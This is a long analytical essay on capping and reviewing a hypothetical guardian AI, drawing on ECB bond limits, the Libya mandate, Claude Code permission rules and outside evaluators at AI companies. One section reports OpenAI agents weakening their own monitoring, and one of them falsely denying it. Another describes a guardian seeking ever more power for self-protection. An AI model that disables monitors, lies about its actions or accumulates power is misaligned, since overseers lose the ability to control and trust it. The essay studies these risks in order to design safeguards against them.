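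4. Nobody gains by lowering the cap. An official who proposes returning to 20 will get the blame if the next crisis needs 25 orders, while nobody will notice the misuse that a lower cap would have prevented.

The cap can keep rising even if nobody exaggerates the need. In the earlier example, the guardian needed more than 20 orders in 5% of months and more than 40 in 1%. Suppose the cap starts at 20, and the founders raise it to meet the need whenever it is too low and never lower it. If the months are independent, the chance of at least one increase is 46% in the first year (1 − 0.95¹²) and 95% within five years. The chance that the cap will pass 40 within five years is 45%.

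In this example, the cap has risen to match the worst month so far, even though the world hasn't become more dangerous. If the founders chose 20 because a higher cap would do more harm than good on average, a series of honest exceptions has left them with a mandate they would have rejected at the start.

### The European Central Bank's bond limits

The European Central Bank's main purpose is to keep prices stable, but the European Union's treaties forbid it to lend to governments or buy bonds directly from them. The EU's Court of Justice allows it to buy government bonds from investors, as long as safeguards keep this from having the same effect as buying them directly from governments.

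In March 2015 the ECB and the euro area's national central banks began buying government bonds on a large scale to bring inflation up to nearly 2%. They limited themselves to 25% of any single bond issue, partly because the ECB didn't want to hold a large enough share to block a deal when bondholders vote on whether to accept a smaller repayment from a government in trouble.

According to *Decision (EU) 2015/2101 of the European Central Bank* (2015), the ECB's Governing Council had planned from the start to review the 25% limit after six months. On 3 September 2015 the council decided to raise it to 33%, effective 10 November. The limit stayed at 25% for any bond where a 33% share would have let the central banks block a deal. The ECB said the increase would let it buy significantly more bonds and help the programme run smoothly. A separate limit prevented the central banks from holding more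 than 33% of any one government's outstanding bonds.

Havlik and Heinemann (2020), in *Sliding Down the Slippery Slope?*, compared the rules over time and found that the ECB had also relaxed its requirements on issuers, credit quality, maturity and yields, and the limits on its share of bonds. The programme was supposed to divide purchases among countries according to their shares in the ECB's capital, which roughly follow each country's size. By the end of 2018, its holdings of Belgian, French, Italian and Spanish bonds had already risen above those shares.

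The ECB's monthly net purchases fell as well as rose. Sciarra's *Legal Limits on the ECB's Actions* puts them at €60 billion at first, €80 billion from April 2016, €15 billion in late 2018 and zero for most of 2019. These figures cover the wider programme, which also bought private bonds. The ECB therefore used its power less when it saw less need, while its rules on what it could buy mostly became looser.

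In December 2018 the Court of Justice upheld the programme in *Weiss*, relying on the 33% limits among other safeguards. Because of the limits, an investor who bought a bond from a government couldn't be certain of reselling it to a central bank. Germany's constitutional court also treated the limits as important, though it objected to the programme on other grounds in May 2020.

Early in the pandemic, on 12 March 2020, the ECB's president, Christine Lagarde, said the bank was "not here to close spreads" (the gaps between governments' borrowing costs). Six days later the ECB announced a new €750 billion programme. *Decision (EU) 2020/440 of the European Central Bank* (2020) excluded the programme's holdings from the 33% limits, only seven weeks after the ECB had restated its reason for having them. The Decision explained that the Governing Council would consider revising "self-imposed limits"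 if they hampered action that its mandate required.

Suppose a government has issued €10 billion of a particular bond. The ordinary programme could hold €3.3 billion of it, and the pandemic programme could now buy another €2 billion, for a total of 53%. Havlik and Heinemann point out that the old limit stayed in the ordinary programme's rules but no longer restricted the central banks' total holdings. Similarly, a guardian's ordinary budget would no longer limit its total use if the program counted an emergency budget separately.

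The ECB also raised the new programme's size to €1,350 billion in June 2020 and €1,850 billion in December. It moved the earliest end date from December 2020 to June 2021 and then to March 2022.

### Did the emergency justify it?

*Legal, compliant and suitable* (Grund, 2020) defended the pandemic programme soon after the ECB announced it. The gap between Italian and German borrowing costs had roughly doubled in less than a week, and if such gaps had kept growing, the ECB's interest rate decisions might have had little effect in some countries. Grund also argued that the Court of Justice had never required a particular numerical limit. It had approved two earlier programmes without one, and in *Weiss* its concern was whether investors could be certain of reselling their bonds.

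There was also a practical argument. If the central banks reached the 33% limit on German bonds, they would have to stop buying them, and the ECB would then break another limit, which set how purchases were divided among countries. Founders can expect similar conflicts if they set a guardian's ceilings separately and its workload then grows.

Sciarra answers that the ECB weakened several safeguards at once. It set aside the 33% limits, relaxed the rule on dividing purchases, and admitted Greek bonds, which the ordinary programme excluded because of their low credit quality. Grund's defence also counted the €750 billion total as a safeguard, but within nine months the ECB had raised it to almost two and a half times that amount. A defence of one exception is weaker if it depends on other limits that the same body can raise.

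Havlik and Heinemann take a middle position. They accept that the severe crisis probably gave the ECB a convincing justification for a time, but think that purchases on the same scale and in the same pattern would be highly problematic once the crisis was over.

Part of this history doesn't fit the ratchet well. The pandemic programme stopped adding to its holdings in 2022. GlobalCapital's *ECB risks disturbing nest of German legal vipers* reported in 2020 that the ECB was considering giving the ordinary programme the same freedom, but ECB board member Yves Mersch rejected the idea.

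It is also unclear whether the exception became the new baseline. *The Transmission Protection Instrument* (ECB, 2022) describes a later bond-buying scheme with no advance limit on its size, but Gerner-Beuerle and Küçük note in *Consistency and Coherence in Adjudicating the ECB's Unconventional Monetary Policy* (2021) that a 2012 scheme had none either. The 2012 scheme required governments to accept economic reforms, and the 2022 scheme requires them to follow sound economic policies, so the ECB replaced limits on quantity with conditions that require judgment.

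The case is good evidence that an institution will set aside its own limits when its purpose seems to require it, but weaker evidence that such exceptions become permanent. Nobody can measure how much worse the crisis would have been if the ECB had kept to its 33% limit.

### Permission rules that accumulate

Users of AI agents raise limits too, usually for more ordinary reasons. Claude Code can ask its user before it runs a shell command (a typed instruction to the computer). To stop the questions, the user can add a rule that allows certain commands in advance.

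Anthropic reported that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had added a rule allowing shell commands. About 5% of users allowed any command, and another 43% had rules almost as broad, such as one allowing any Python command. The share of users with a rule was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed altogether.

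This looks like the ratchet on a small scale. When a question interrupts a job, the user adds a rule to get the job done, and the rule remains afterward. Deleting it would bring the questions back. But the figures don't show how often people removed rules or how much of the growth came from new users, and Anthropic published them as part of its case for making auto mode the default.

Anthropic had auto mode suspend the broadest rules, which reduced permissions that individual users had little reason to reduce themselves. A guardian's founders could copy this by keeping a list of every increase they have made to the ceilings and a single procedure for suspending them all. They could then return to the original ceilings without having to win a separate argument about each increase.

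### Agents that make their own exceptions

In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which its AI agents had weakened the systems that monitored them. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that both agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards, then took routine instructions as permission to weaken them. One later falsely denied what it had done. Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that the incidents happened during internal coding tasks and that OpenAI didn't consider them its most severe.

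OpenAI suggested that the agents might have been too persistent in finishing their tasks, but said it had no satisfying explanation. Two cases can't show how common the behaviour is, and neither led to a permanent change in the rules. They do show that an agent can read an exception into an instruction when nobody intended one.

A guardian could make the same mistake with an instruction such as "calm the border as quickly as possible". The mandate should therefore state that no instruction about a task can change a ceiling or switch off monitoring. The program that enforces the ceilings should accept changes only if the amending body has cryptographically signed them, so that the ceilings stay the same however the guardian interprets its instructions.

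### A duty to stay powerful

Some purposes make the ratchet much worse. The night-watchman state that inspired Neyman's proposal has a duty to protect its monopoly on violence. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* gives the example of dismantling militias that threaten to limit the state's ability to protect people. Neyman thinks it makes sense for an ASI to carry out the same basic duties among countries. The duty to protect the monopoly is understandable, since a guardian can't keep the peace if a rival can defeat it.

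But the same reasoning supports almost any increase in power. The guardian could ask for more surveillance to find threats to itself, more computing power to stay ahead of rival AI systems, and more weapons in case it needed to fight them. It could even treat a proposal to lower its ceilings as a threat to peace.

The guardian's power can also create the threats that seem to justify increasing it. Suppose it asks for 1.5 times the strength of its strongest rival, which starts at 100, so the founders give it 150. The rival is alarmed and adds strength equal to half the guardian's, which brings it to 175. The guardian now asks for 262.5. In general, if the guardian wants *a* times its rival's strength and the rival adds *b* times the guardian's strength to its original *r*₀, the guardian's strength *g* settles where

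*g* = *a*(*r*₀ + *bg*), or equivalently *g* = *ar*₀ / (1 − *ab*),

as long as *ab* is less than 1. With these figures, the guardian ends up with a strength of 600, although the original threat was only 100. If the rival adds 0.8 times the guardian's strength instead of half, *ab* is 1.2 and the requests never stop growing. The guardian could describe its rival accurately every time.

Founders can reduce this danger by leaving survival out of the guardian's purposes. The mandate could still let it repair its own systems, block intrusions and call for help, under separate ceilings that don't depend on its rivals' strength. Its need to protect itself shouldn't justify raising any ceiling, and lowering one through the agreed procedure should never count as an attack.

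These rules would leave the guardian more vulnerable. A determined alliance might overpower it, so the founders would have to defend it with their own forces or accept that it could lose. They might still prefer that to a guardian that nobody could defeat.

### Rules for changing a ceiling

There are several ways to slow the ratchet, and each has a cost:

| Rule | What it helps prevent | Main cost |
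|---|---|---|
| Only a separate body can amend the mandate | The guardian, its operator or the panel raising a ceiling to approve an order | The body may be slow or deadlocked |
| Every increase expires | A crisis figure becoming the normal one | A power may lapse while people still need it |
| Increases take effect after a delay | Permanent decisions made in a panic | The increase may come too late |
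| Lowering a ceiling takes fewer votes than raising it | Ceilings that only go up | A hostile minority could weaken the guardian |
| The guardian may not lobby | A very persuasive system arguing for its own power | Founders lose some expert advice |

The ECB's experience shows why a separate body should control increases. The Governing Council set the bond limits, decided when its mandate required more, and changed the limits itself. Courts could review its decisions, but GlobalCapital expected the pandemic programme to escape a legal challenge mainly because it would end before the courts could act. A guardian's amending body should therefore have to consent before an increase takes effect. Its members shouldn't also sit on the panel that approves orders, because someone who wants to approve a particular order will find it harder to judge the ceiling fairly.

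A temporary increase reliably expires only if the old ceiling returns automatically. The ECB's 25% limit came with a scheduled review, which led to a higher limit. The ECB also promised to run its pandemic programme until at least the end of 2020, which set no latest end date. A better clause for a guardian would be "The cap returns to 20 on 1 June unless the amending body approves a new increase." The body should have to examine new evidence each time, or renewals will become a formality.

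A delay gives people time to find mistakes and calm down. But the ECB changed course in six days, and a 90-day delay would have postponed the programme it announced on 18 March until 16 June. Delays therefore suit permanent increases. In a crisis, the founders can rely on the temporary grants and emergency reserves described earlier, as long as those also have fixed limits.

Voting rules involve a similar compromise. Suppose the amending body has five members who judge independently. Each supports a justified increase 80% of the time and an unjustified one 30% of the time:

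| Votes needed to raise a ceiling | Justified increases that pass | Unjustified increases that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 94% | 16% |
| 4 of 5 | 74% | 3% |

Requiring a fourth vote stops most of the unjustified increases that would otherwise pass, but it also blocks about a fifth of the justified ones. If the guardian could persuade all five members with the same misleading argument, the extra vote would help much less.

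Lowering a ceiling could take only two votes. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a small precedent, in which the company paused internal access to a model after it failed in ways that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI restored limited access only after building new tests and adding monitoring. A company can manage for a while without a new model, but pausing the guardian would help a country that plans an invasion. The founders could make a two-vote reduction last only 30 days unless a majority confirms it, and set a minimum level of power that two votes can't remove.

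The ban on lobbying is the hardest rule to write, because the guardian may know more than anyone about what it needs. The founders could have the guardian publish the same kinds of facts every month, such as how many orders the cap blocked, and answer the amending body's factual questions. Other people would decide whether to propose an increase and would write the arguments for it.

Even then, the guardian could use its actions to press for a higher cap. It could use up its 20 orders on minor disputes early in the month, so that the cap would block a later order to stop a war. The amending body should therefore review how the guardian used its existing allowance before considering a larger one.

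### Separating a justified revision from a ratchet

Some increases are right. The founders will choose the first ceilings with little evidence, and some of their guesses will be too low. Before approving a permanent increase, the amending body could ask four questions:

1. Would the founders have chosen the higher ceiling at the start if they had known what people know now? To answer this, the body should repeat the original calculation with the new evidence, including any new evidence of misuse.
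2. Does the argument support this particular number? If the case for going from 20 to 30 would work equally well for going from 30 to 45, it has no natural stopping point.
3. Did the need come from outside? An increase is suspect if the guardian wasted its allowance or provoked the threat.
4. What evidence would bring the ceiling down again, and who will look for it?

The ECB's 2015 increase does fairly well on the second question, because it kept the lower limit wherever 33% would have let the central banks block a deal. The 2020 decision does well on the third question, since the pandemic was a real external shock, but badly on the second, because the argument that a limit hampers necessary action can be made against any limit. A Claude Code rule that allows every command fails the second question completely.

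The body should also look at the whole history of changes. If the first ceilings were honest guesses, some of them should turn out to be too high. If each change were independent and equally likely to go up or down, the probability of eight increases in a row would be 1 in 256. But the world may have become more dangerous, or several increases may share one cause. The ECB's looser rules, for example, all made it easier to buy more bonds. A one-sided record is still a good reason to recalculate every ceiling from scratch, including those nobody has complained about.

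When a proposal fails the test during a real emergency, the body can still approve extra orders until a fixed date and leave the permanent cap at 20. These temporary grants also provide evidence about whether the cap is too low. If the founders' estimates were right, the guardian should need more than 20 orders in about three months out of 60. The probability of ten such months in separate crises would be less than one in a thousand, so seeing that many would give the founders good reason to raise the cap permanently. Ten months in a single long war would be much weaker evidence, because one unusual event could explain them all.

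## Designing external review of purpose judgments

External review gives the purpose test to a body that neither the guardian nor its operator controls, because a panel that answers to the operator could approve whatever the operator wants. The founders have to decide what triggers a review, whether it comes before or after the action, what record the guardian keeps, how far the panel defers to the guardian, who appoints the panel and what it can order. Nobody has set up this kind of review for a guardian AI. The closest evidence comes from a UN military mandate, a court dispute over a central bank and the outside evaluators who now work inside AI companies.

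### What triggers a review

A program should trigger most reviews based on facts it can check. It might send the panel every order to destroy something, every order that exceeds an operation's planning figure and every first use of a power against a country. If the guardian chose which orders to send, a faulty guardian could avoid review by labeling its worst orders routine.

States also need a way to complain, because a program that checks the guardian's orders can't detect a failure to give one. If the guardian ignores an army massing on a border, the program has nothing to check. But a complaint shouldn't automatically suspend an order, or a state told to withdraw its army could keep it in place by complaining.

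Random checks can cover small actions that nobody complains about. Suppose 20 of the guardian's 1,000 data centre inspections in a year are really attempts to steal trade secrets for its operator. If each inspection has a 5% chance of review, the probability that the panel reviews at least one of the 20 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A 10% chance of review raises this to about 88%. The panel would still have to recognise the attempted theft.

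### Before or after the action

Reviewing an order first makes proper orders wait, and reviewing it afterwards lets improper ones do harm in the meantime. Let *p* be the share of orders that are improper, *d* the share of those that the panel would catch, *h* the harm from an improper order, *v* the share of that harm that reversing the order would undo, and *w* the cost of making a proper order wait. If the panel never rejects a proper order, reviewing first is better when

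*pd*(1 − *v*)*h* > (1 − *p*)*w*.

The left side is the harm that only an earlier review would prevent, and the right side is the cost of delay. Suppose 5% of orders are improper and the panel would catch 80% of them:

| Order | *h* | *v* | *w* | Harm prevented | Cost of delay | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy 200 tanks | 1,000 | 0% | 10 | 40 | 9.5 | Review first |
| Ban military flights for 12 hours | 100 | 90% | 10 | 0.4 | 9.5 | Act first |
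| Destroy 200 tanks an hour before an invasion | 1,000 | 0% | 2,000 | 40 | 1,900 | Act first |

Irreversible actions usually need review beforehand because a later ruling can't undo them. The panel can review urgent reversible actions afterward because it can still undo most of the harm. The last row is the hard case because the invasion would be irreversible too.

In that case, the guardian could first take a reversible holding action, such as jamming the army's communications for 12 hours, and ask the panel about the tanks in the meantime. If this cut the harm from waiting from 2,000 to 20, the harm from delay would fall to 19, and reviewing first would again be better. When no holding action would work, the founders have to choose between trusting the guardian with an irreversible act and accepting that it will sometimes act too late.

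Drafters shouldn't classify an action as reversible just because the guardian can stop it. A country could lose a city during a 12-hour flight ban if its neighbour took the opportunity to attack.

A later review also has to finish while its ruling can still affect the outcome. Germany's constitutional court ruled on the ECB's bond purchases in May 2020, more than five years after they began. According to Feichtner's *In the Name of the People?*, the purchases had reached about €2.1 trillion by November 2019. If a guardian's order lasts 30 days, the panel should have to rule on it within the first few days.

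### What the guardian must write down

The guardian should write down all its reasons before it acts, not only its aim. For each order, the record should contain:

- the aim, and what authorises the particular target and amount of force
- the evidence for the order, where it came from, and any evidence against it
- the milder options and why the guardian rejected them
- the harm it expects, including harm to people outside the dispute

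Before acting, the guardian could send the panel a cryptographic hash of the record, a short code calculated from its text, to prove that the record already existed. If anyone changed the text later, it would no longer match the hash. The hash can't show that the reasons are honest or the evidence is real, so the panel should get satellite images and other data directly from their sources.

Some of the record will have to stay secret, since an aggressor could use it to hide its next attack. But the country that receives the order needs to know enough to answer the case against it. The panel could see the full record, the country the allegations and the main evidence, and the public a summary.

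### How far the panel should defer

Suppose the guardian orders the three brigades back from the border because it thinks another warning has only a 60% chance of working. The panel's experts put the chance at 90%, though competent analysts disagree. The guardian's record also leaves out the danger that insurgents will attack the border towns once the brigades have gone. The panel's decision then depends on its standard of review:

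| Standard | What the panel asks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Manifest error | Could any competent analyst have reached this judgment? | The order stands |
| Adequate record | Did the guardian consider and document the main harms and alternatives? | The guardian must explain the risk to the towns |
| Fresh judgment | Would the panel have issued this order? | The panel cancels the order and has the guardian send a warning |

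The dispute over the ECB's purchases involved all three. In *Weiss* (2018), the EU's Court of Justice gave the bank broad discretion and looked only for manifest errors. The court asked whether the purchases were suitable and necessary, and accepted the bank's reasons. Feichtner recounts that inflation had been −0.2% before the programme, and that buying private assets had failed to raise it as intended. The court agreed that the bank had no milder option and noted safeguards such as the bond limits.

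Germany's constitutional court asked for this ruling, then refused to follow it. In May 2020, seven of the eight judges who heard the case called the EU court's reasoning "simply not comprehensible". They thought proportionality also required weighing the benefit for price stability against the effects on public debt, savings, pensions, house prices and failing companies that cheap credit kept in business.

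The German judges held that they couldn't tell whether the purchases were disproportionate, because the ECB hadn't documented any such weighing. Egidy (2021), in *Proportionality and procedure of monetary policy-making*, notes that they left open the possibility of judging the balance themselves in a later case.

The German court had no authority over the ECB, so it ordered the German government and parliament to make sure within three months that the ECB assessed proportionality and documented the result. Otherwise, Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, would have to leave the programme and sell the bonds it had bought.

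The parties settled the matter within that deadline. The ECB's Governing Council discussed proportionality at its June meeting and allowed the Bundesbank to pass confidential documents to the German government, which could share them with parliament. In July, parliament declared itself satisfied. Most of the complainants then asked the court for access to the documents, but the court rejected their application in 2021. The European Commission also began legal action against Germany over the judgment, but dropped it in December 2021 after the German government affirmed that EU law takes precedence.

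The judgment had a hostile reception. Feichtner reports that most commentators were baffled, partly by the court's understanding of monetary policy. Egidy argues that courts shouldn't weigh monetary policy against its side effects at all, because weighing makes sense only if either side could win, and the EU treaties make price stability the ECB's primary objective. Egidy also doubts that a duty to document would make the bank more accountable to voters, and prefers strengthening its dialogue with the European Parliament and its transparency rules.

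A guardian's founders can avoid the first problem by stating in the mandate whether peace takes priority over everything else. If the purpose test includes a question about balance, they should also state that an order can fail the test even when it would prevent a war.

The objection about expertise is harder to answer. Judges who know little about armies can notice that a record omits the border towns, but they can't easily tell whether a warning would have worked 60% or 90% of the time. That favours the adequate-record standard, which also leaves the guardian some room for judgment. But that standard can be easy to meet. The ECB satisfied the German parliament with a discussion and some documents and carried on buying bonds, and a guardian could produce an excellent record for almost any order in seconds.

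The founders could therefore require stricter review for actions that would do more harm. The panel might check a short flight ban only for manifest errors and a complete record, but make its own fresh judgment before the guardian destroys anything. To make that judgment, the panel would need military experts on its own staff.

The mandate must also name a single final reviewer. The German court treated part of an EU ruling as not binding in Germany, and Feichtner cites two scholars who feared that courts in Poland and Hungary would follow its example. If American and Chinese courts could each overrule the panel, the guardian might receive opposite instructions about the same border.

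### Libya: an enforcement mandate with no reviewer

The UN Security Council's Resolution 1973 is closer to a guardian's mandate, because it authorised force to protect people. The council adopted it on 17 March 2011, as Libyan government troops advanced on the rebel city of Benghazi. Ten members voted for it, and Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstained. Its purpose was to protect civilians, and it let states take "all necessary measures" to do so. It also set a fixed limit by excluding "a foreign occupation force of any form" from Libyan territory.

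No foreign army occupied Libya, but Britain, France and Italy sent military advisers to the rebels, and Qatar later acknowledged that hundreds of its soldiers had been there. Whether these deployments broke the council's limit depends on what counts as an occupation force. With a reliable count, a program could have checked a limit of 50 foreign military personnel, but it could not have checked the limit as the council worded it.

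The larger dispute was over the purpose. NATO bombed government forces for seven months. In April, the leaders of the United States, Britain and France wrote that their mandate was not to remove Muammar Gaddafi, Libya's ruler, by force, but that they couldn't imagine a future for Libya with him in power. France also dropped weapons to the rebels. In October, the rebels killed Gaddafi after a NATO air strike on his convoy.

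Russia, China, India, South Africa and Brazil objected that NATO had used a mandate to protect civilians in Libya to pursue regime change. NATO's defenders answered that civilians would remain in danger as long as Gaddafi's forces could attack them. That argument is plausible, but it would justify almost any attack on his government. In 2016, a committee of the British parliament concluded that the operation had drifted into regime change by the summer of 2011.

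States had to inform the UN of the measures they took, but while the bombing continued, no independent body could rule on whether those measures served the purpose. The authorisation had no end date. Ending it required a new resolution, which Britain, France or the United States could have vetoed. The Security Council ended it on 31 October, 11 days after Gaddafi's death.

In November 2011, Brazil proposed a remedy in a paper called *Responsibility while Protecting*. It would have required states to use force only as a last resort, to stay within their mandate and to cause less harm than they prevented. Brazil also wanted better procedures for the UN Security Council to monitor how states interpreted and carried out its resolutions. The paper didn't specify who would do the monitoring or what they could order.

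American and European diplomats worried that Brazil's conditions, especially the requirement that states first exhaust every peaceful option, would delay urgent action. Brazil softened that condition the next year, but the council never adopted the proposal. The quarrel over Libya also hurt the prospects of later mandates. Russia cited Libya when it joined China in vetoing a resolution on Syria in October 2011.

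A clause ending the authorisation after 60 days might have forced the council to face the dispute, because the states doing the bombing would have needed to persuade at least some of their critics to renew it. But a renewal could fail while civilians were still in danger. A guardian's founders could reduce that risk by letting purely defensive measures continue for a while after an authorisation expired.

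### Who appoints the panel and what it can order

Three of the countries bombing Libya could veto any Security Council attempt to stop them. A guardian's panel could have the same fault if the founding powers divided its seats among themselves. Suppose three powers each appoint three of its nine members. With majority voting, any two powers could turn the guardian against the third. If an order needed seven votes, the three appointees of a power planning an invasion could block any order to stop it.

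A better rule would require all three powers to accept every member, so that nobody on the panel owes the job to any single power. Members could serve a single long term, and the founders could fix the budget in advance so that no power could threaten to cut it. But the powers might reject every candidate with strong views, or fail to agree and leave seats empty. The mandate would need a way to break deadlocks, such as drawing lots from a list prepared by outside experts.

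The panel also needs powers suited to different faults:

- If reasons are missing, it can demand them by a deadline and suspend the order in the meantime.
- If an order is improper or too strong, it can cancel, shorten or reduce it.
- If the order has already done harm, it can require repairs or compensation from a fund that the founders set up.
- If the same fault keeps returning, it can suspend one of the guardian's powers and refer the matter to the body that amends the mandate.

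The program that enforces the ceilings should carry out the panel's suspensions, so that they don't depend on the guardian's cooperation. The mandate should also state what happens if the panel misses a deadline. An irreversible order should not go ahead without approval, and a reversible one should lapse. These defaults give an aggressor a reason to cut the panel's communications, so the panel needs reserve members in several places.

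The panel shouldn't be able to order an attack, because anyone who captured the panel would then gain control of the guardian's weapons. When the guardian wrongly fails to act, the panel can publish its own view and require the guardian to reconsider and explain itself. That remedy is weak during an invasion, but a stronger one would let the panel command the guardian.

### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

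AI companies have recently begun giving outsiders internal access to examine their systems. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, would receive access similar to an employee's. The company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it lets outsiders see the evidence and publish their conclusions.

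OpenAI followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit research lab Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. The terms vary, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) illustrate:

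| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six people | Six weeks from early December | Six people for four months |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessors | A handful of models and selected internal tests | Selected models, training data and monitoring records |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally | Two public reports |
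| Redaction | Anthropic can require it within preset categories | OpenAI can request it for non-public information | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

*アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) lists what Anthropic normally withholds from METR, including customer data, legally privileged information and the internal design of its models. METR can publish its opinion on whether a redaction was justified. However, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that Anthropic decides what falls within the redaction categories.

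OpenAI keeps more control. It approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides whether to grant any further access they request. Transluce can report which requests OpenAI refused, and can take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive Transluce's unredacted findings. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research faces an unusual restriction and can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research can establish it independently. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of a promise by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access.

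METR's work at Anthropic shows the value and limits of private access. In October, METR reviewed whether Anthropic's models might cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' wishes. Anthropic could redact anything in the review or veto its publication. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that Anthropic made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions. 春夏冬 reports that examples from the private version of Anthropic's report led METR to judge the company's monitoring weaker than the public evidence suggested.

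In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that this time Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR explains that it could disclose whether Anthropic had used its redaction rights and whether the findings depended on the missing material.

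A committee of the British parliament then asked about the redactions. In a letter to the committee's chair on 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, declined to provide the full report because the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues more broadly that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. The October and November reviews both criticised Anthropic, which counts against the idea that METR simply approves what the company does, but they don't rebut the claim about authority.

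### What a guardian's reviewers would need

The evaluators' main power is to publish. That may embarrass a company, but a critical report won't restore an army the guardian has wrongly destroyed. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such programmes may achieve little if their findings carry little weight in decisions. A panel reviewing a guardian's judgments would need the power to stop an order, under terms the operator couldn't withdraw or rewrite.

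Someone other than the operator should decide what to redact. Otherwise the founding governments would be relying, as the British committee did, on a review whose main evidence they couldn't see. Each government could send security-cleared experts to read the unredacted record, and a judge they all accepted could decide what to withhold from the public. Each extra reader, however, would increase the risk of a leak to a future aggressor.

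The panel would also have to work much faster. METR had about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for 11 weeks, or roughly 27 person-weeks, to work on one main question. At that rate, reviewing 20 orders a month would take nearly 130 full-time staff. Most orders would be simpler to assess, but some would need an answer within an hour. The panel would need people on duty day and night who already knew the region, and it would need to have examined plans before the crisis.

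The panel would also need to test the guardian itself. EconoTimes quotes Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face as saying that repeating a test of today's AI may require the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and that evaluators can get misleading results if they leave out the software around the model. The panel should therefore have an exact copy of the guardian and its software, on computers with no connection to any weapons. It could then change the facts of a crisis and see whether the guardian's decision changes. A stolen copy would be extremely dangerous, so the founders might have to protect the panel's computers as closely as they protect the guardian itself.

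## Checking whether reviewers can judge the guardian

A panel with its own satellite images, expert staff and the power to stop an order may still be unable to tell proper orders from improper ones. The founders can measure this ability before relying on it by giving the reviewers a mixture of orders that the founders already know to be proper or improper. They would record the detection rate, which is the share of improper orders the reviewers refuse, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of proper orders they refuse by mistake. The founders need both because a panel that refused nine in ten orders at random would have a detection rate of about 90%, but its false alarm rate would be just as high.

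Nobody has run such a test on a guardian's panel. The closest large experiment concerns people who approve the commands of a coding agent.

### People approving a coding agent's commands

In August 2026, Anthropic published a study of 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor. The testers worked with Claude Code in a practice environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, so approving it did no harm. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode.

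The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, and auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic's figures imply this breakdown:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Adding a tester to auto mode would have raised the number of commands caught from 937 to only 943. If testers and auto mode had missed commands independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 that auto mode allowed. They caught six, so those commands were probably harder for people too.

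The testers' refusal rate also fell over the session, from about 17% of dangerous commands early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so this decline comes from comparing different people. Those who reached 50 requests may have included more people who clicked quickly from the start.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of those requests are probably safe, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude submits for approval. They may reject many of these over taste, but the gap suggests that people pay more attention to a few large decisions than to many small ones. A panel might therefore be better at judging the plan for a whole operation than each order within it.

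Anthropic sells Claude Code and used the study to justify making auto mode the default. It didn't report how many harmless commands the testers and auto mode refused in the experiment, so we know the detection rates but not the false alarm rates. People might also guard their own projects more carefully than a practice environment. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. That also favors auto mode, but an AI model graded the sessions, and the people who used auto mode may have had different habits or tasks.

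The 13.6% is a poor forecast of how a guardian's review panel would perform, because the jobs are very different. The testers judged short commands in the middle of other work, whereas a panel would have experts, outside evidence and often several hours. But the testers' commands were clearly dangerous, while an improper order to an army might look exactly like a proper one. The decline over a session is more relevant, because a panel could also see dozens of good orders before a bad one. Founders should measure detection at the end of a long shift as well as at the beginning.

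### How many actions to audit

Detection rates matter most when reviewers check only a sample. Let *p* be the share of actions that are improper, *d* the detection rate and *n* the number of actions that the reviewers pick at random. The chance that they catch at least one improper action is

1 − (1 − *pd*)ⁿ.

For a 95% chance, they need

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *pd*).

If 1% of actions are improper, the number of audits depends on the reviewers as follows:

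| Reviewers | Detection rate | Audits needed |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 299 |
| As good as auto mode in the study | 89% | 336 |
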